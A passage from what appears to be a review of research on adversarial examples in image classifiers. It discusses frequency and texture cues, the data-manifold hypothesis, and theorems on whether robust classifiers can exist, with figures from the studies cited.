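From such cases they argue that a network can't always be both accurate and robust. Suppose people see only $x_l$, so that $x$ and $x_l$ have the same correct label. A network that labels the two images differently is wrong about at least one of them. If the perturbation budget is larger than the distance between them, an attacker can replace $x$ with $x_l$, so such a network can't be both right about $x$ and robust at $x$. The logic is sound, but it applies only when the budget is that large. Removing all the fine detail from a photograph will often change pixels near sharp edges by more than the 3% that the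 standard budget allows.

The eight photographs are also hand-picked, and another experiment by the same group suggests that they are unusual. Networks trained only on low parts scored between 61.7% (at $r=4$) and 77.1% (at $r=16$) on ordinary test photographs. Networks trained only on high parts scored 20.0% at $r=4$ and between 9% and 13%, about chance, at larger $r$.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filtered the test images as well as the training images and got a much stronger result than Wang and colleagues. Their networks classified more than 50% of ImageNet photographs correctly, out of 1,000 classes, from fine detail so faint that the researchers had to amplify it to show it in print. Fine detail therefore carries information about the class, and a network can learn to use it. Networks given only blobs of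 colour still classified more than 30% correctly. Wang and colleagues' result was probably weaker because their test images contained low-frequency content that was absent from the training images.

### What adversarial training does to this reliance

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies disturb a network by adding one wave pattern at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was far more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. When they confined random noise to a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

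The same trade-off appears with everyday image damage. Random noise has much more high-frequency content than photographs do, while fog mostly affects low frequencies. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 68% to 83% under shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, but lowered it from 90% to 73% in simulated fog. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) also reports that standard models rely more on high frequencies and robust models on low ones. According to a survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), attackers can exploit this because adversarial training moves the decision boundary much further away in high-frequency directions but leaves models more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

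Frequency doesn't predict everything, however. When Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the training should have prepared it for fog.

### The band people use to recognise objects

None of these experiments measured which frequencies people rely on. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* using critical-band masking, a method that began in hearing research. They hid one band of frequencies at a time under noise and measured how much recognition suffered.

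1. Convert ImageNet photographs to grey and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add random noise confined to a band one octave wide, where an octave is a doubling of frequency. There are seven bands and four noise strengths.
3. Ask the observer which of 16 categories, such as cat, boat or chair, the image shows.
4. For each band, find the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%.
5. Fit a bell curve to these thresholds. Its width at half height is the width of the observer's "channel".

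The team tested 14 people and 76 networks on the same 1,100 photographs. The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred near 39 cycles per image, so people relied mainly on frequencies between about 28 and 56 cycles. (Fitting each person separately and then averaging gives 1.43 octaves.) Earlier studies had found a similar width for recognising letters. Noise outside the band is often plainly visible but does little harm to recognition. The channel therefore shows the detail people use to categorise objects, which is a much narrower range than they can see.

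Network channels ranged in width from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98 octaves, for an adversarially trained network. Even the narrowest covers a nearly fivefold range of frequencies, compared with a twofold range for people, so noise that people can ignore still disrupts the networks. The 5.98 figure is doubtful, because the supplement lists that network among twelve that were too inaccurate on the grey, low-contrast images to be tested.

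What counts as "high frequency" also depends on an image's resolution. A CIFAR-10 photograph is only 32 pixels wide and holds at most 16 cycles from side to side, so all its detail is coarser than the band people used on ImageNet photographs. If people miss the high-frequency part of a CIFAR-10 image, it is probably because that part is faint, since it is unlikely to be too fine.

Subramanian and colleagues found that, among their adversarially trained networks, stronger training went with higher robust accuracy and a wider channel, the reverse of what we would expect if a wide channel caused vulnerability. The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in robust accuracy in this group. That result comes from an attack that could change each pixel by 0.1, about six times the more usual 4/255. At 4/255, the link between width and robustness in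 these networks disappeared. The team argues that the networks differ little in robustness to the weaker attack because even light adversarial training is enough to resist it.

Among the other networks, those with narrower channels tended to have higher robust accuracy, and the team suggests that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. But most of these networks have poor robustness, and the team did not test the idea by narrowing a channel.

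The wider channel after adversarial training seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that such training makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies. Low contrast may explain part of the conflict. Every image in the masking test has low contrast, and adversarial training makes networks worse at low-contrast images, so noise in almost any band may be enough to make them fail. Subramanian and colleagues also point out that, even in people, adding noise at a frequency gives different results from filtering that frequency out.

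### A cat with an elephant's skin

Texture is the other proposed difference. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) by giving each image the shape of one category and the texture of another. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, scan an image with small filters.) They made 1,280 of these images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, using style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

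Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions said that there was no right answer. Researchers call this the cue-conflict test, and its score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that the observer assigned to the shape's category, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number assigned to the texture's category. Answers that match neither category don't count.

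People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn to use shape, and ResNet-50's usual bias toward texture comes largely from its training images.

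Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the test to vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Most scored higher than older classifiers but well below people.

| Observer | Shape bias | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |
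| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, an image network trained on captions | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, multiple-choice questions | 52.9% to 73.8% | Gavrikov and colleagues |

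Changing the wording of the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. But the language model itself doesn't seem to add much shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven models with the image networks inside them, and only four differed significantly, two with more shape bias and two with less. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores may not hold for current systems. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that using language to guide an image network's training shifts it from texture towards shape, as measured on a small cue-conflict set made for the purpose. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) pursues the same goal with training modelled on how human eyesight develops.

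### Is the texture bias real?

Several groups now doubt that the cue-conflict test measures what it is meant to. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the score is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same 80% shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The images are also hard to interpret. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, agreement on the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They built a cleaner set of images with separate shapes and textures, on which ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, or essentially no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

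Style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the image than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on style-transferred images did.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. They measured how much accuracy an observer loses when one cue is missing, instead of putting cues in conflict. They removed texture with a smoothing filter that spares edges, and local shape (the contours of an object's parts) by cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling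 the squares. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Without local shape, the same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and twenty people kept 76%.

These figures show, without using style transfer, that older networks rely heavily on small pieces of contour, much more than people do, and that better training closes most of this gap. They don't show that texture is unimportant to networks, because by Burgert and colleagues' measurements the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

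### From different cues to adversarial examples

Networks' use of fine detail explains only part of their adversarial vulnerability. Several proposed defences removed fine detail with JPEG compression, and they failed. According to Yin and colleagues, the perturbations that a standard attack finds for an ordinary network contain more high-frequency content than photographs do, but the network is also sensitive at nearly every other frequency, so an attacker who has to avoid fine detail can still find errors at other frequencies.

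Wang and colleagues tried to make a network more robust by smoothing the filters in its first layer, which makes it less responsive to fine detail. At the strongest setting, smoothing cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 63.1% and raised accuracy under a multi-step attack of about 8/255 from 0.3% to 8.6%. Adversarial training gave 70.7% clean accuracy and 40.3% under attack.

Other researchers have designed attacks that use low frequencies, according to the review of earlier work in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024). In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) conclude that adversarial examples are not inherently high-frequency or low-frequency, and that their frequencies depend on the dataset, differing markedly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding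 and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the model's own frequency bias as a factor. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that a model's sensitivity to particular frequencies varies with the dataset, training method and architecture. These findings suggest that non-robust features are not limited to fine detail.

The argument from texture bias to adversarial vulnerability is even weaker. When people see a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, they can notice the skin and still call the animal a cat, so the cue-conflict test measures how people categorize images and doesn't show which differences they notice. A network that classifies by shape still computes that shape from pixel values, which an attacker can alter.

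Shape bias varied widely among Subramanian and colleagues' 76 networks. Networks with a narrower channel tended to have more of it, and the channel's three properties accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias. Robust accuracy showed no such pattern across the whole set, and most of the networks had little robustness whatever their shape bias. The robustness that Geirhos and colleagues gained by training on repainted images was against random damage such as noise and contrast changes, a much easier test than an attack.

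Networks can also become more robust without relying more on shape. Kim and colleagues examined 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. On the original cue-conflict images, adversarial training appeared to increase shape preference more than methods designed to do so. On the cleaner images, it did not significantly change this preference, and the networks did not get better at recognising shapes or textures.

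## Do adversarial examples lie outside the data, and can any classifier avoid them?

An attacker who has to avoid fine detail can still fool a network, so no single kind of image pattern accounts for the vulnerability. A broader explanation is based on where photographs lie in the space of all possible images. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each input value. Photographs differ in far fewer ways, such as lighting, pose and the shape of the object, so they lie near a curved surface called the data manifold. The number of input values is called the ambient dimension, and the number of independent ways the data vary is called the intrinsic dimension.

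Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at 9 to 32, depending on the method. For MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, their estimates ranged from 13 to 38. Photographs of dogs and churches had nearly the same intrinsic dimension at 64 pixels across as at 320 (about 29 and 31 by one method), although the larger images have 25 times as many input values.

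From any CIFAR-10 photograph, a few dozen directions lead to other plausible photographs and about 3,000 lead off the manifold. Training constrains the network's output only near the manifold. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples exist because a small step off the manifold can take an image to where the output is unconstrained. People can still classify such images, since a cat photograph with a little static on it still looks like a cat. Haldar and colleagues describe a human boundary between categories that covers every possible image, and a network boundary that matches it on the data but is an extrapolation everywhere else.

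### A dented decision boundary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a shape for the boundary a network draws between classes. Imagine that all photographs lie on a flat sheet halfway up a room, with cats and dogs mixed together. A classifier could divide the room with vertical walls that wind between the cats and the dogs, but it is easier to separate them by height, although the photographs all lie at the same level. The boundary can then be a second sheet, almost touching the first, with shallow dents so that it passes just below every cat and just above every dog.

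Shamir and colleagues argue that training tends to produce this second sheet. The boundary starts in a random position, and wherever it passes on the wrong side of a training image, each training step bends it towards that image. The resulting dents can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply with height. That steepness also puts adversarial examples close by, because a tiny move downwards takes a cat image through the boundary.

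The model explains why a perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole doesn't look green or mushy. The perturbation is at right angles to the direction of real guacamole pictures, so it resembles noise. The model also explains why adversarial training reduces accuracy: it thickens the sheet of images, which forces the decision boundary into deeper dents with sharper bends.

The model also offers another explanation of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with the next-class rule. The attack lifts birds above the cat boundary, where they are labelled "cat", and pushes cats below it, where they are labelled "deer". A new network's boundary must pass below the lifted birds and above the lowered cats, so it ends up roughly where the first network's was, just below the real cats. Shamir and colleagues say this explanation need not contradict the one based on non-robust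 features.

To test the model, they measured how nearly perpendicular adversarial perturbations are to the manifold by dividing each perturbation's length by the length of its component along the manifold. For a manifold of dimension $k$ in a space of dimension $n$, a random vector gives a ratio of about $\sqrt{n/k}$, so most vectors are nearly perpendicular to the manifold when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. On artificial data of known shape, where a random vector would give 4.9, the ratio was 33 and 18 for two curved manifolds and 1.0 for a flat one.

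For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They also ran attacks confined to the manifold and attacks confined to directions perpendicular to it.

| Dataset | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Length of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | Length of off-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted |
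|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

Confining an attack to the manifold therefore makes it much longer, while confining it to perpendicular directions barely lengthens it. But these figures are also close to what chance would produce. If the boundary is locally flat and the network is equally sensitive in all directions on average, confining an attack to $k$ of the $n$ dimensions lengthens it by a factor of $\sqrt{n/k}$, which roughly matches the first column of figures, and confining it to the other dimensions lengthens it by 1% or 2%. The results on real images show that perpendicular directions are enough to fool a network, but they are weak evidence that training makes the network especially steep in those directions, as the dents require. Only the curved artificial data clearly support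 that.

To people, the on-manifold attacks also look different from the off-manifold ones. One that changed the classifier's label from 7 to 9 drew a loop at the top of the digit, so a person would read it as a 9 too. The off-manifold attack left a faint cloud of noise around the 7.

### More pixels without more information

Haldar and colleagues proved a version of the off-manifold hypothesis for a simple network with two layers, trained until it converges. In their model the data form $k$ clusters, each with one of two labels. The points in a cluster vary in $d$ dimensions and sit in a space of $D$ dimensions, which leaves a gap of $g=D-d$. Each cluster also has its own fixed random offset, of typical size $\tau$ in each coordinate. The theorem says that, with high probability, a perturbation $z_\perp$ perpendicular to the manifold fools the network and has a size of at most

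$$\|z_\perp\|_2=O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k\,g\,\tau^2}}\right),\qquad \|z_\perp\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of clusters that carry the rarer label. Take $\tau^2$ proportional to $d/D$, the largest order that the assumptions allow. As pixels are added, $g\tau^2$ then approaches a constant, so the straight-line length levels off. The largest change to any single pixel falls towards zero, because the attacker can spread the same length over more pixels.

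The proof also shows that training does not ignore the directions the attacker uses. In a converged network of this kind, every first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights include the inputs' offsets, and the attacker pushes along a combination of those offsets. If the data lay exactly in a flat subspace with no offsets, the perpendicular part of the weights would shrink to zero by the end of training and this weakness would disappear. An offset also identifies its cluster and therefore predicts the label, which makes it a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The feature account and the off-manifold account therefore describe the same weights in this model.

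The team then added grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises the ambient dimension but leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. As the border grew, the length of the $L_2$ perturbation needed to fool the network fell, then levelled off as predicted. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. The networks were more vulnerable at higher resolution, but this test is less clean than the border experiment because it used an $L_\infty$ limit, which allows a perturbation five times as long in $L_2$ at 320 pixels as at 64.

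### Errors that stay on the manifold

If leaving the manifold caused every adversarial example, an attacker who had to stay on it would find none. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset in which they could check this. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. Since a formula generates every image, its manifold is known exactly. An ordinary attack altered the pixels. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the nearest point on the manifold to an attacked letter, they almost always got the original letter back, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at right angles. (A random perturbation would do much the same, since the transformations have only six dimensions.)

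Their on-manifold attack changed the formula's settings instead of the pixels, and it also found errors, though with much more difficulty. For datasets without a formula, they trained a generator to imitate the manifold. The resulting attacks made changes that people can see and describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but attacks not restricted to the manifold succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes that an attacker finds by searching for them. Training on these examples improved accuracy on unmodified images, most of all when there were few training images.

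Their definition requires the original label to remain the most probable one after the attack. They therefore object to Tsipras and colleagues' proof that accuracy and robustness conflict. In the example with 400 weak features, an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.2 typically produces an input that is more likely to belong to the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is choosing the more probable label.

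Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, made a harder task for which a computer could still supply the correct labels. The classifier has to decide whether the curve in each image crosses itself. They trained on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, to approximate unlimited data.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.75% |
| Most damaging attack on the curve's settings, with the label recomputed | 94.8% |
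| Pixel attack of $L_2$ length 0.15, very hard to see | 12.86% |

Making the on-manifold attack larger did not make it more damaging, because a large change either altered the true label or made the crossing easier to see. The remaining on-manifold errors also tended to involve curves that were close to one with the opposite label. Kindermans and Staats estimated this distance for each curve. Of the images that the network got wrong without any attack, 53% were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 6% of images in general. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer than typical images. Pixel attacks worked on almost any curve, however obvious the crossing. When Kindermans and Staats trained the network on images with random pixel noise, which thickens the manifold, most of the pixel attacks failed, and the ones that worked were again on curves close to one with the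 opposite label.

This is the best evidence for the off-manifold hypothesis, because the manifold is known exactly and the network had nearly all the data it could use. But it comes from one artificial task, and the judgement that people would also find the remaining errors hard is based on looking at examples, not on testing participants. Nobody can say precisely where the manifold lies for photographs. Kindermans and Staats add that defences built on the hypothesis have a poor record.

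### Two spheres

The intrinsic dimension is small in all these cases, but *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a manifold with nearly as many dimensions as the space around it. The data lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier has to say which sphere a point is on, and computing the point's distance from the centre always gives the right answer.

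A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, and so never left the manifold, still found errors. Points on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is a fact about spheres that holds for any classifier. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, $\mu$ the fraction of the sphere that $E$ covers, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point of $E$.

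1. Ask how to arrange errors of total share $\mu$ so that they are as far as possible from everything else. A known theorem of geometry says that the best arrangement is a single cap around one pole. Any other arrangement is closer to the average point.
2. Work out how far down the cap reaches. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and for large $n$ it follows a bell curve with that standard deviation. A cap with share $\mu$ therefore starts at a height of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$ above the equator.
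3. Almost every point is within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt n$ of the equator, so the average distance to the cap is about the same as that height:

$$d(E)\ \lesssim\ \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the bound is $2.33/22.4\approx 0.10$. To double the distance to 0.21, the classifier would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three kinds, and all of them came close to the bound.

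A classifier with no errors has no misclassified points for an input to be near, so the theorem doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable. One of the three kinds of network can represent the perfect solution, and it learned that solution from 50 million training points. With one million, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet most of the 500 numbers that describe its boundary were wrong. These errors averaged out for a typical point, but an attacker could exploit them. When the team started this network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss improved, but adversarial examples appeared after about 1,000 steps.

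Classifiers can be more robust on real images than on spheres. A sphere is equally wide in every direction, whereas MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about a fifth as far. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't force the network to be this fragile.

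### A theorem about every classifier

Shafahi and colleagues removed the condition that the classifier must make mistakes. Their theorem, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), concerns images whose $n$ values run from 0 to 1, so that they fill a cube. It needs two assumptions. The probability density of class $i$ must nowhere exceed some number $U_i$, and the classifier must assign less than half of the cube to that class. Then a random image from class $i$ is either misclassified already or has an image with a different label within straight-line distance $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

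$$1-U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The theorem relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. If a region fills at least half of a high-dimensional cube, then the region and all points within a short distance of it together fill almost the whole cube. Applied to the images that the classifier does not call cats, this means that hardly any volume is both inside the cat region and far from its edge. Because the density is limited, few real cat images can lie in that volume.

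The standard CIFAR-10 budget allows a perturbation of length 1.74. If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube, $U_i$ would be 1 and the theorem would leave at most about 7 images in a million safe. But suppose the class fills only half the cube's width along 18 of the 3,072 axes and is spread evenly otherwise. Its density is then $2^{18}$, about 262,000, and the formula gives a negative probability, which tells us nothing. So the theorem is valid, but a slight restriction on the data is enough to make it irrelevant. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. The natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the images that a network assigns to it, and if they sit deep inside that region, far from its edge, the argument doesn't apply to them. (How large these regions are for real networks is a separate measurement.)

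### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class concentrated if nearly all its images lie in a set whose volume is exponentially small in $n$:

$$q(S)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\epsilon}$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the class, $S$ the small set, and $C$ a constant. (The word is unfortunate, because concentration of measure describes almost the opposite situation, in which probability is spread over the whole space. "Localised" is clearer.)

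By their first theorem, if some classifier has an error rate of at most $\delta$ under perturbations of length $\epsilon$, then at least one class must be localised in this way. This is because an image is safe only if it lies at least $\epsilon$ inside its class's region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge. Shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume. If most images of a class are safe, they must fit into a similarly small part of its region.

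Localisation isn't sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes might occupy the same small set, so the second theorem also requires separation. If each class has its own small set, and at most a share $\gamma$ of any class falls within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets, then a classifier exists with an error rate of at most $\delta+\gamma$ under attack. It assigns to each class everything within $\epsilon$ of that class's set, and may misclassify the few images where these zones overlap. Pal and colleagues also give a distribution on a sphere for which Shafahi's kind of bound gives no useful limit and a flat cut through the sphere is a robust classifier.

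This is consistent with the impossibility results, which are about data that are spread out. Which theorem applies to photographs is an empirical question. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tried to answer it with three sets of pictures that they shrank to several sizes. The sets contain pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and pictures made by ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box that contains it and is aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. For the seeds, the typical side of the box fell from 45% of the range of pixel values at 32 pixels across to 5% at 96 pixels. Shafahi's bound gives no useful limit for classes this small.

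The volumes are rough estimates. A box needs more images than there are input values, so the team generated at least 30,000 altered copies per class from a few hundred or a few thousand originals. These copies stay close to their originals, which probably makes the box too small. The box around all the seed pictures together also shrank with size, so part of the effect reflects what pictures in general have in common. The team did not test whether the classes are far enough apart for Pal and colleagues' second theorem to apply, a test it considers generally intractable for real images.

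They then trained 192 networks, with and without defences, and measured the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels across, the change needed fell about sixfold for the most robust food classifiers and more than twentyfold for the most robust generator classifiers. Higher resolution made attacks easier even though the theorem that predicts this doesn't apply.

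Whether the attack became easier depends on the measure. Its straight-line length on the most robust food classifier rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. But enlarging a picture from 64 to 400 pixels stretches the distances between pictures about sixfold, so relative to those distances the attack became less than half as long. The change per pixel accounts for this stretching and is probably also closer to what a person would notice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the combination of geometry and data or the design of neural networks. Pal and colleagues' first theorem is at least consistent with the second possibility, since the classes meet the condition that a robust classifier requires.

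### What human vision proves

Pal and colleagues cite human perception as a reason to doubt that adversarial examples are unavoidable. People classify photographs well, and changes of the size that fools a network rarely affect their answers. The impossibility theorem covers every way of dividing the cube into categories, including the human way. If photographs met its assumptions, nearly every photograph would have an almost identical counterpart that people put in a different category. This doesn't seem to happen, so the assumptions are probably false for photographs. That agrees with the volume measurements and is an argument against the claim that no classifier can be robust.

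Using people as evidence that a robust classifier can exist is partly circular. The correct label of an image is the one that people give, and researchers try to choose perturbation budgets within which people keep their answer, so people pass the test partly by construction. Even so, an accurate and stable way of labelling photographs does exist at small budgets. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, this is only approximately true if Bartoldson and colleagues are right that people would label about 90% of the attacked images correctly.

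The argument doesn't show that people would withstand an attack aimed at them. An attacker can compute an attack on a network from its weights, but nobody can do this for a brain. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had been optimised against a network, and networks also resist many attacks built for a different network. Pal and colleagues call human robustness imperfect, and they cite it without measuring it.

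Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Pal and colleagues' theorems don't show how to build one in general, and other researchers have proved that finding one can be computationally hard. In the two-spheres task, a network that could represent the perfect answer had not learned it after a million examples but had after 50 million.

Shamir and colleagues guess that people avoid being fooled because their visual system learns what natural images look like, through evolution and early childhood, and maps each image it receives to the nearest natural one. This would discard any perturbation perpendicular to the manifold of natural images. They did not test this on people. They suggest the same step as a defence for networks, but concede that nobody can yet define the manifold precisely enough and that removing some of the surplus dimensions removes only part of a perturbation.

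## How many more images does a model accept as a cat than a person does?

Salvatore and colleagues collected images of any kind that a network confidently labels as cats, whereas the manifold theories start from photographs and consider images close to them. They estimated that for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the collection has about 3,000 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. By the same measures, real photographs of one class have about 10 or 20. They conclude from this gap that networks accept exponentially more images as cats than people do, and that this excess is why adversarial examples exist.

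The number of images a set can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. If you can take ten distinguishable steps in each independent direction, a set with 20 dimensions holds $10^{20}$ different images, and a set with 3,000 dimensions holds $10^{3000}$. The researchers call this gap exponential misalignment. Their claim that the gap is exponential depends on whether the estimated dimension accurately reflects how many images a set contains, and on whether the estimates for people and networks measure the same kind of set.

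### Collecting the images a network accepts

For a class $c$, such as "cat", the perceptual manifold is the set of all images to which the network gives that class with a probability above a threshold $p_0$:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\{x\in[0,1]^D \mid p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

$D$ is the number of input values, each between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues set $p_0$ to 0.9, roughly the average accuracy of their networks on clean test images. No one can list the members of such a set, so they sampled it by projected gradient ascent.

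1. Start from an image of random static, with every value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Work out how each value affects the log-probability of "cat", and move all the values a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of the range.
4. Repeat until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9, and keep the image.

They did this up to a million times per class. Robust networks sometimes needed extra noise or momentum in the search, and the search failed altogether in two cases, dogs for one robust network and horses for another. Each run stops as soon as it succeeds, so the samples come from the part of the set that is easiest to reach from static.

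### Two measures of dimension

The participation ratio measures how evenly a sample spreads over different directions. It uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of the sample along its main axes:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis and $k$ if it is spread equally over $k$ axes. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18=2$, because the ratio counts the weaker axes only in part.

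The other measure, two-nearest-neighbour, uses the ratio $\mu$ of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest one. If the samples fill a set of dimension $d$ evenly, the share of them with a ratio below $\mu$ is $1-\mu^{-d}$. The median ratio is 2 on a line, about 1.035 in 20 dimensions, and about 1.0002 in 3,000 dimensions, where nearly all points are about equally far apart. Fitting the formula to the observed ratios gives $d$.

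This works only if the samples are dense enough for neighbouring samples to be close together, and the number needed grows exponentially with $d$. A million samples are far too few for thousands of dimensions. The estimates for networks were still rising with the logarithm of the sample size at the largest size used, so Salvatore and colleagues report them as lower bounds.

| Set of images | Input values | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour |
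|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one class | 3,072 | about 3,000 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, average class | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| ImageNet photographs, one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not reported |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not reported |
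| Photographs of scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, full-size images of the same scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

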